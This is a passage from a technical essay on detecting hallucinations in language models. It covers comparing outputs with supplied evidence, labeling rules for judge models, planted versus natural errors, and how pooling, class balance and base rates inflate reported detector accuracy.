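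Self-contrast can also miss an error that has nothing to do with K. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Venn had a famous brother. If the obituary doesn't mention her family, both completions may include him, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Kim and colleagues distinguish wrong answers that become correct when someone rephrases the question from wrong answers that recur under every phrasing. Adding K changes the prompt, so it might happen to correct an error of the first kind, but an error of the second kind would appear in both texts.

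### Errors that remain when the model has the facts

Whether T_k can serve as a standard depends on how often a model is wrong despite having the facts. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, produced relevant figures while collecting training data for a detector. They used two open mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many subnetworks. Each model answered 2,318 questions about news from 2024 and 2025, once from memory and once with evidence in the prompt, usually a short news passage. Another model, GLM-5.1, labeled the answers as hallucinated or grounded.

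| Model | Labeled hallucinated, no evidence | Labeled hallucinated, with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 85.4% | 13.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 99.7% | 66.2% |

Evidence helped Gemma much more than it helped OLMoE, a smaller and older model. Some of OLMoE's remaining errors are unmistakable. In one passage, the new darts champion was a 28-year-old named Humphries, but OLMoE gave his age as 32 and got his first name wrong. In another answer, it dated an outbreak on a cruise ship to early 2023 and cited the passage as the source, although the passage contained no date.

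Other labels are doubtful. The instructions for GLM-5.1 were to look for "unsupported or hallucinated content", so it could label a true detail that a model added from memory as a hallucination. When asked who had won a directing award, Gemma answered "Greta Gerwig", while the passage identified the winner only as the director of *Barbie*. Gerwig did direct *Barbie*, but GLM-5.1 labeled the answer hallucinated. Yet it accepted Gemma's answer of "Luke Humphries" for the darts champion, although the passage gave only the surname. At least one question came with no evidence, even in the condition that was supposed to include it.

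A human annotator rechecked 200 answers without seeing the labels, and disagreed with 20 of the 100 "hallucinated" labels and 7 of the 100 "grounded" ones. If those error rates applied to the answers with evidence, Gemma's hallucination rate would be about 17% instead of 13%, and OLMoE's about 55% instead of 66%. This correction is rough because the sample mixed answers with and without evidence, and in half of it GLM-5.1 disagreed with a simpler labeling method. Still, mislabeling on this scale can't explain Gemma's fall from 85% to 13%.

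When T and T_k give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. On these questions, assuming that T is wrong is reasonable for Gemma, which was wrong far more often without evidence, but not for OLMoE, whose answers were mostly wrong even with evidence. The assumption is also less reliable on familiar subjects, because when a model makes few errors from memory, a larger share of the differences will come from mistakes in T_k.

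### Models that override the facts or add to them

A model may keep its own answer even when K contradicts it. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing one fact in a scientific paper so that the correct answer to a question changed too. Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept its old answer on 20.1% of the questions it had answered correctly from the original paper. After on-policy distillation, in which a larger model guides a smaller one on text that the smaller one has written, its accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, but it kept the old answer 35.8% of the time.

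The increase was about 5 percentage points where the model had a weak preference for the original answer before training, and about 20 where it had a strong one. Self-contrast could therefore miss a false answer that the model strongly prefers. That answer could remain in T_k even when K is correct, and the two completions would then agree.

Models may be especially likely to retain outdated information even when given a text that corrects it. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a fact's tendency to change over time was the most consistent sign that a supplied text would fail to change a model's answer. People most need to supply current information for facts of this kind.

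Models also invent details that are missing from the text they receive. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, gave 35 open models artificial documents and asked about people and details that weren't in them. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models to 5–7%. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers to more than 10%. KoLA's prompts are much shorter, so its models had less to search through.

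Finding facts and avoiding made-up ones seem to be separate skills. In one set of runs, Qwen3 235B answered 89% of all questions correctly but invented answers to more than 20% of those about missing information. Roig also found that most models invented less at higher temperatures than at 0, which Yu and colleagues used for T_k.

Other tests that supply the source text show similar problems. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for selected models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. On *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.6 for answers based on a supplied document. The points lost don't reflect errors alone, because in the original version of the test a factually correct answer also failed if it didn't properly address the user's request (Google DeepMind, 2024). All these models are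 more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

### Supported, contradicted or not addressed

Many false alarms come from treating a missing fact as a contradicted one. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes two sets of judge-model instructions that differ on this point. Under one, any claim that the reference answer doesn't support is a hallucination. Under the other, a hallucination has to contradict the reference or contain a specific detail that is verifiably false.

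A three-way verdict makes the same distinction by labelling each claim in T as supported by K, contradicted by K or not addressed by K. It handles some difficult cases better than others.

| Claim in T | Verdict against K | Does the verdict help? |
|---|---|---|
| A true fact that isn't in K | Not addressed | Yes, it avoids a false alarm |
| A false belief that also appears in T_k but not in K | Not addressed | Partly, because agreement with T_k no longer counts as support |
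| An invented event that K doesn't rule out | Not addressed | No, the error escapes unless someone checks further |
| The wrong outcome of a trial held after training | Contradicted | Partly, because the claim is false but reveals little about memory |
| A different ending to a story | Contradicted | No, because K isn't a record of the world |
| An outdated figure that is also in K | Supported | No |

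The negotiations after Evesham, which Yu and colleagues call a hallucination, belong in the third row. De Montfort's death doesn't rule out talks between the king and the remaining barons, so a strict judge would have to answer "not addressed". An encyclopedia would settle part of the matter, because in T, the talks prevent further conflict, but rebels held out until 1267.

Complete fabrications are hard to contradict for the same reason. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* gives the example of a response that lists the "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the 20th century. No such device exists, so an ordinary history of technology would not mention it, even to deny that it exists. Finding nothing in a wide search is good evidence against a supposedly famous invention, but weak evidence against something obscure, such as a childhood notebook.

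Suppose T makes 20 claims, of which 15 are true and 5 are false. K supports 6 of the true claims, contradicts 2 of the false ones and doesn't address the other 12. A test that flags every claim K doesn't support will flag 14 claims, including all 5 errors, for a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 1. Flagging only contradictions gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.4. The three-way verdict can't find the other 3 errors either, but it identifies the 12 claims that need more evidence.

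A claim that is missing from K sometimes contradicts it. If K is a complete list of a country's presidents, a text that names anyone else as president is wrong. A judge therefore needs to know whether K is complete on the point in question. A list of events extracted from one article usually isn't.

Three verdicts may also be too few. Xu and colleagues used five labels for claims, including one for invalid compositions. That label would fit the claim in T_k that de Montfort's death caused the rebels' defeat, because K includes both his death and the battle but no causal link between them.

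### Uses that survive these objections

A difference between K and T is most informative when K contains the answer to a question with only one answer, such as who won a battle or what year someone changed jobs. If K is reliable and T gives a different answer, T is wrong. Comparing T with K therefore suits tests on prepared historical texts, if the annotators check the facts and the score counts contradictions rather than omissions.

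Anyone who has such a K can compare T with it without generating T_k. T_k is more useful for finding the cause of an error. If T contradicts K but T_k agrees with K, the model can probably use the correct fact but didn't recall it unaided. If both completions contradict K, either the model is overriding a correct fact or K is wrong, so a person should check the source. If T agrees with K but T_k doesn't, the model has probably misread or mishandled the longer prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this way of comparing the three texts.

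The test can also compare two versions of a model on the same prefixes. Gaps in K affect both versions, so a large fall in contradictions probably means the newer version is more accurate on the facts K covers. It could also mean the newer version makes fewer specific claims, so the comparison should include the number of supported claims.

If a model gives probabilities for many events reported in news published after its training, comparing them with the outcomes can measure how well it forecasts. Comparing a model's output with a work of fiction can measure how closely it anticipates that particular author's plot.

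## Can the reported accuracy of detectors be trusted?

Researchers test a detector on texts whose errors they already know, so its published accuracy depends on how they obtained the texts, labeled them and averaged the results. Some reported scores are less reliable than they appear. For example, the published averages don't reproduce the reported correlation of 0.61 for self-contrast.

### Planted errors and unprompted errors

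Models make errors in unpredictable places, and finding them takes a lot of checking. Many benchmarks therefore start from a true text and plant errors in it. For example, *HaDeS* (2022), a benchmark for detecting false words in free-form text, used software to alter words in Wikipedia passages and crowd workers to judge whether the altered words were hallucinations.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert the errors in HaluText, a set of English and Chinese texts. They first examined which facts models tend to get wrong, and found high error rates for numbers and dates. Three models then rewrote true passages and answers by swapping one person or place for another, changing numbers or inventing details. In a passage about the song "There! I've Said It Again", for example, a model replaced one songwriter with another and changed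 a run of 29 weeks to 28. All three models rated each rewritten text, and the researchers kept it only if every rating was high enough.

A detector can do well on edited texts by learning to recognize the editing. Suppose the true biography of Clara Venn, the invented chemist, says that she joined Harwell in 1957, a year after finishing her doctorate in 1956. If an editor changes only 1957 to 1962, the sentence contradicts itself. A model that makes this error itself will probably continue with "six years after", because it generates each word to fit the text so far. A detector trained on edited texts may learn to flag details that clash with their surroundings, which won't help when the surroundings fit the error.

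Planted errors also reveal less about what happens inside a model when it makes a mistake. *UHGEval* points out that researchers can properly compare a model's internal states at false and true words only if the model made the errors itself. In an edited passage, a probe can detect only how the model reacts to reading someone else's error.

Qiu and colleagues tested how well training on planted errors carries over to new texts. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on HaluText and tested them on new HaluText passages that shared no facts with the training set. Both models improved, which Qiu and colleagues attribute mainly to learning the patterns of the errors. On texts from other benchmarks, fine-tuning improved the models' results in Chinese but worsened them in English. The errors in the English test, like those in HaluText, were written by a language model on request, so even a different way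 of planting errors was apparently enough to cancel the benefit.

The difficulty of planted errors is also hard to control. On average, the models that Qiu and colleagues tested caught 88% of texts with obvious errors, 77% of those with moderate errors and 82% of those with subtle errors. The models may have flagged texts with subtle errors more often than those with moderate ones because some of the former contain extra invented details, such as a magazine's supposed confirmation of a song's ranking, and a detector only has to find one error to flag a text.

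Collections of unprompted errors can be unrepresentative in other ways. For *UHGEval*, five models each continued the openings of Chinese news articles from 2015 to 2017. Software picked the three most fluent continuations of each opening and kept the one with the lowest *keyword precision*, the share of its keywords that appear in the rest of the article. GPT-4 then marked keywords that conflicted with the article, and people checked its labels. This left 5,141 of the 17,714 candidates.

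This selection favors errors that introduce a new name or number. A continuation that gave the right people the wrong roles could have a keyword precision of 1, so annotators would probably never see it. A detector that counts unfamiliar names may therefore score higher on these continuations than on ordinary text. The set also can't be used to estimate how often models make errors, because it includes only texts that contain them.

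### The rule for labeling an answer

Labelers also need a rule for what counts as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* measured how much the choice of rule matters. Three small open models each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator checked all 900 answers. A second annotator labeled a third of them and agreed with the first on 90%. Language models then labeled the same answers under the study's two rules: *reference faithfulness*, which rejects any unsupported claim, and *factual correctness*, which rejects only contradicted or false ones.

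The rules conflict when an answer is true but contains more information than the reference. When asked which city the River Yarra flows through, one model gave the reference answer, "Melbourne", but added that it is the capital of Victoria. The human annotator accepted the answer under the factual rule, but GPT-5-mini rejected it under the faithfulness rule.

The table shows GPT-5-mini's mistakes under each rule, judged against the human labels, and its agreement with those labels (Cohen's kappa).

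| Rule given to GPT-5-mini | Correct answers it rejected | Hallucinations it accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 266 of 499 | 13 of 401 | 0.41 |
| Factual correctness | 60 of 499 | 67 of 401 | 0.71 |

Switching between the factual and faithfulness rules changed 30% of the labels with short instructions and 34% with more detailed ones. Changing only the level of detail changed 4% of the labels under the factual rule and 10% under the faithfulness rule. Under the faithfulness rule, the three models would appear to hallucinate in 73% of their answers, compared with 45% according to the human annotator.

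Extra detail caused many of the false alarms. The researchers took 138 answers that both annotators had accepted and cut each down to its core. GPT-5-mini rejected 53% of the full answers under the faithfulness rule but only 23% of the shortened ones.

A more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Under the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 correct answers by the model Mistral, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28. Under the factual rule, GPT-5.4 rejected 40 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 24.

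Many published tests of detectors used cruder labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* lists several from 2024 that counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3 or 0.5. The Melbourne answer has 19 words and shares one with the one-word reference, so it scores 2 × 1/(19 + 1) = 0.10 and would count as a hallucination.

The study didn't score any detectors, so it doesn't show whether their ranking changes with the rule. It cites *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), among other work, as evidence that badly chosen labels can misrank them. A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives four brief true answers, four long true answers with extra details, one brief false answer and one long false answer. One detector gives high scores to the false answers and the other gives high scores to the long answers.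 Counting ties as half, their AUROCs are:

| Detector | Factual rule | Faithfulness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes false answers | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recognizes long answers | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The useless detector wins under the faithfulness rule because the labels themselves depend on length.

Under the factual rule, labels are also less reliable for long answers. The three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The longest answers in the study had 128 tokens, so labels for whole biographies may be worse.

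### Metrics that disagree

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets of dialogue and question answering. It covered 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five decoding methods (ways of choosing the next token). Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, have labeled responses that the metrics can be compared with. The table gives results for five metrics.

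Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue, and GPT-4 acts as a judge. K-BERTScore compares the meaning of the response with that of the source. Q² turns the response into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The ensemble combines these four with a consistency score. The columns for Critic and GPT-4 show weighted F1, and the others show the area under the precision-recall curve.

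| Dataset | GPT-4 | Critic | Ensemble | Q² | K-BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Begin, TC | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Begin, WoW | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was the most reliable detector, with the ensemble close behind. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but its average of 0.74 can't be compared with the ensemble's 0.72 because they are different kinds of score. Only GPT-4 and Critic can be compared directly in the table, and Critic did better on two of the three Begin sets. Critic did badly on HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT had written on request, although half of that test was dialogue, like Begin.

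Unbalanced data can make a poor metric look good. On the CMU and TC sets, the consistency score and K-BERTScore labeled every response a hallucination. Because the labels in those sets were heavily skewed, these results often matched those of better metrics. Kulkarni and colleagues call this agreement a mirage.

They also tested whether scores changed with the size of the model that wrote the responses, and report that only the GPT-4 judge showed a consistent effect, rating larger models as better. Their published p-values support this less clearly, because four other metrics, including ROUGE-L and Q², also have p-values below 0.05 on both datasets. The test detects any difference between sizes, whether scores improve or worsen, and K-BERTScore sometimes got worse as models grew. Gemma models often declined to answer, and the metrics scored this behavior in opposite ways, with low K-BERTScores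 but good results from Critic and GPT-4.

### Recognizing hard questions

A detector can score well without examining the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous chemists and gets 10 wrong, then answers 100 about obscure chemists and gets 70 wrong. A detector that only recognizes whether the chemist is famous has an AUROC of 0.81. Within either group it is no better than guessing, because it has only learned to separate easy questions from hard ones.

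Seo, Lee and Yeo, in *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), proposed the *approximate question-side effect* (AQE), which estimates how much of a detector's success comes from information in the question rather than information about what the answering model knows. For example, if a detector given only the question reaches an AUROC of 0.81 and a probe of the model's activations reaches 0.85, most of the probe's success could come from the question. Seo and colleagues found that patterns in the questions explained much of the reported success at predicting hallucinations.

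A warning that a question is hard may still help a reader. But it can't show which of the six claims in Venn's biography is false, since they all concern the same obscure person. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so that a detector would gain no advantage from recognizing hard questions.

### Pooling tasks with different error rates

Combining several tasks in one score rewards a similar shortcut. In *Grounding Probes*, for example, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on an *observer model*, which reads the source documents, the question and a response that another model wrote. Their method averages the observer's activations over the response's tokens at a middle layer, and a linear classifier converts the average into a probability that the response contains something the documents don't support. This works even when the model that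 wrote the response is closed.

The probes were trained on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth and tested on another 2,700, split equally among three tasks. The best probe used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as its observer.

| Responses compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of data | 0.880 |
| Answers to questions | 0.858 |
| Summaries | 0.838 |
| Average of the three tasks | 0.859 |
| All responses pooled | 0.894 |

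The pooled score is higher than the score for any single task because it also includes comparisons between responses from different tasks. Between 17.8% and 64.3% of the responses contain hallucinations, depending on the task. A detector that gives higher scores to responses from the task with the most errors gets many of these comparisons right without telling good responses from bad ones. A detector that recognized only the task would have an AUROC of 0.50 within each task, but about 0.73 on the pooled responses.

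The same thing happens when researchers pool responses from different models. Hallucinations appeared in 9.3% of GPT-4's responses and 55.8% of Mistral's. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.857 over the six models that wrote the responses.

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on the last token before the response, where the activations can reflect only the documents and the question. These probes scored about 0.52, close to guessing. This doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the prompt should reveal the task, and knowing the task would be enough to score well above 0.52 if the training responses had similar error rates. That one token may have been a poor place to look. Response length provided a better check. Length alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.66, but when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the main probe's score fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

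### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate AUROC doesn't show what share of a detector's flags will be right, because that also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 10% of true claims. In a set of 1,000 claims with 5% errors, 50 are false and 950 are true. The detector flags 45 of the false claims and 95 of the true ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are right. In general,

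precision = e × r / (e × r + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the error rate, r is recall and f is the share of true claims that the detector wrongly flags. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the results are:

| Claims that are false | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 35% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

The detector's recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC are the same in every row. Benchmarks often contain a high proportion of errors, so the precision measured on them can be far too optimistic for a model that makes few errors. At the error rate of 0.8% per claim that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, only about 7% of this detector's flags would be correct. The best entity probe has 72% recall at the same false-alarm rate, so 27% of its flags would be correct at a 5% error rate.

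On RAGTruth, at a threshold of 0.5, the best observer-model probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the pooled responses, 35% of which contained hallucinations. Its F1 fell to about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained hallucinations. The lower hallucination rate isn't the only cause, because the probe also ranked these responses less accurately.

Raising the threshold can make a larger share of flags correct. If 5% of claims were false, a stricter setting with 50% recall that wrongly flagged only 1% of true claims would be right in 72% of its flags. It would miss half the false claims, which might be acceptable when people have time to check only a few.

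### Whether the rankings survive

Defenders of these tests can reply that someone choosing a detector mainly needs to know which one is better, and an imperfect test can still rank detectors correctly. Mathematics supports this if the labeling mistakes are random. Let α be the share of items labeled as errors that are really correct, and β the share of items labeled as correct that are really errors. Then

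measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would have measured AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.71, so the gap between them would shrink but their ranking would stay the same.

HaluText gives this reply some support. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 language models on its planted errors and on 400 texts labelled for naturally occurring errors, some of them from *UHGEval*. The rank correlation between the models' accuracies on the two sets was 0.83 in Chinese and 0.93 in English. Planted errors can therefore be good enough for choosing a general model to act as a judge. But the models varied widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank, and the correlation for recall in English was only 0.59. The result is also weak evidence about detectors trained on planted errors, since the fine-tuned Qwen models improved on HaluText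 but did worse on another English benchmark.

The labeling study is harder to reconcile with the defense because the mistakes it found were systematic. The faithfulness rule penalized true answers for extra detail, so it could favor any detector that gives long answers high scores. Collecting more answers labeled the same way would make the ranking of detectors more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

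Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison of metrics supports broad conclusions better than it supports a ranking of the metrics. They report that decoding methods that favor the most probable words produced fewer hallucinations than random sampling, and that every metric except the consistency score showed a significant effect of decoding method on both datasets used for this test. But the ranking changed with the data. Critic scored 0.06 higher than GPT-4 on one Begin set and 0.25 lower on HaluEval's dialogues.

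The observer-model results suggest that the ranking of detectors depends more on the measure than on whether scores are pooled or averaged. Rathmayr and colleagues compared their best probe with LettuceDetect, a classifier that marks unsupported spans, on the same 2,700 responses. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.030 when pooled, by 0.026 when averaged over tasks and by 0.031 when averaged over the models that wrote the responses. Pooling raised both detectors' scores but hardly changed the gap. However, LettuceDetect had the higher F1 at a threshold of 0.5, with 0.792 compared with the probe's 0.763.

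Comparing scores from different papers is much riskier. The probe's pooled AUROC of 0.894 is higher than the 0.857 reported for LUMINA, which compares a model's predictions when given relevant and random documents. But LUMINA's figure comes from separate tests on GPT-4 and ChatGPT responses, on which the probe averaged only 0.818.
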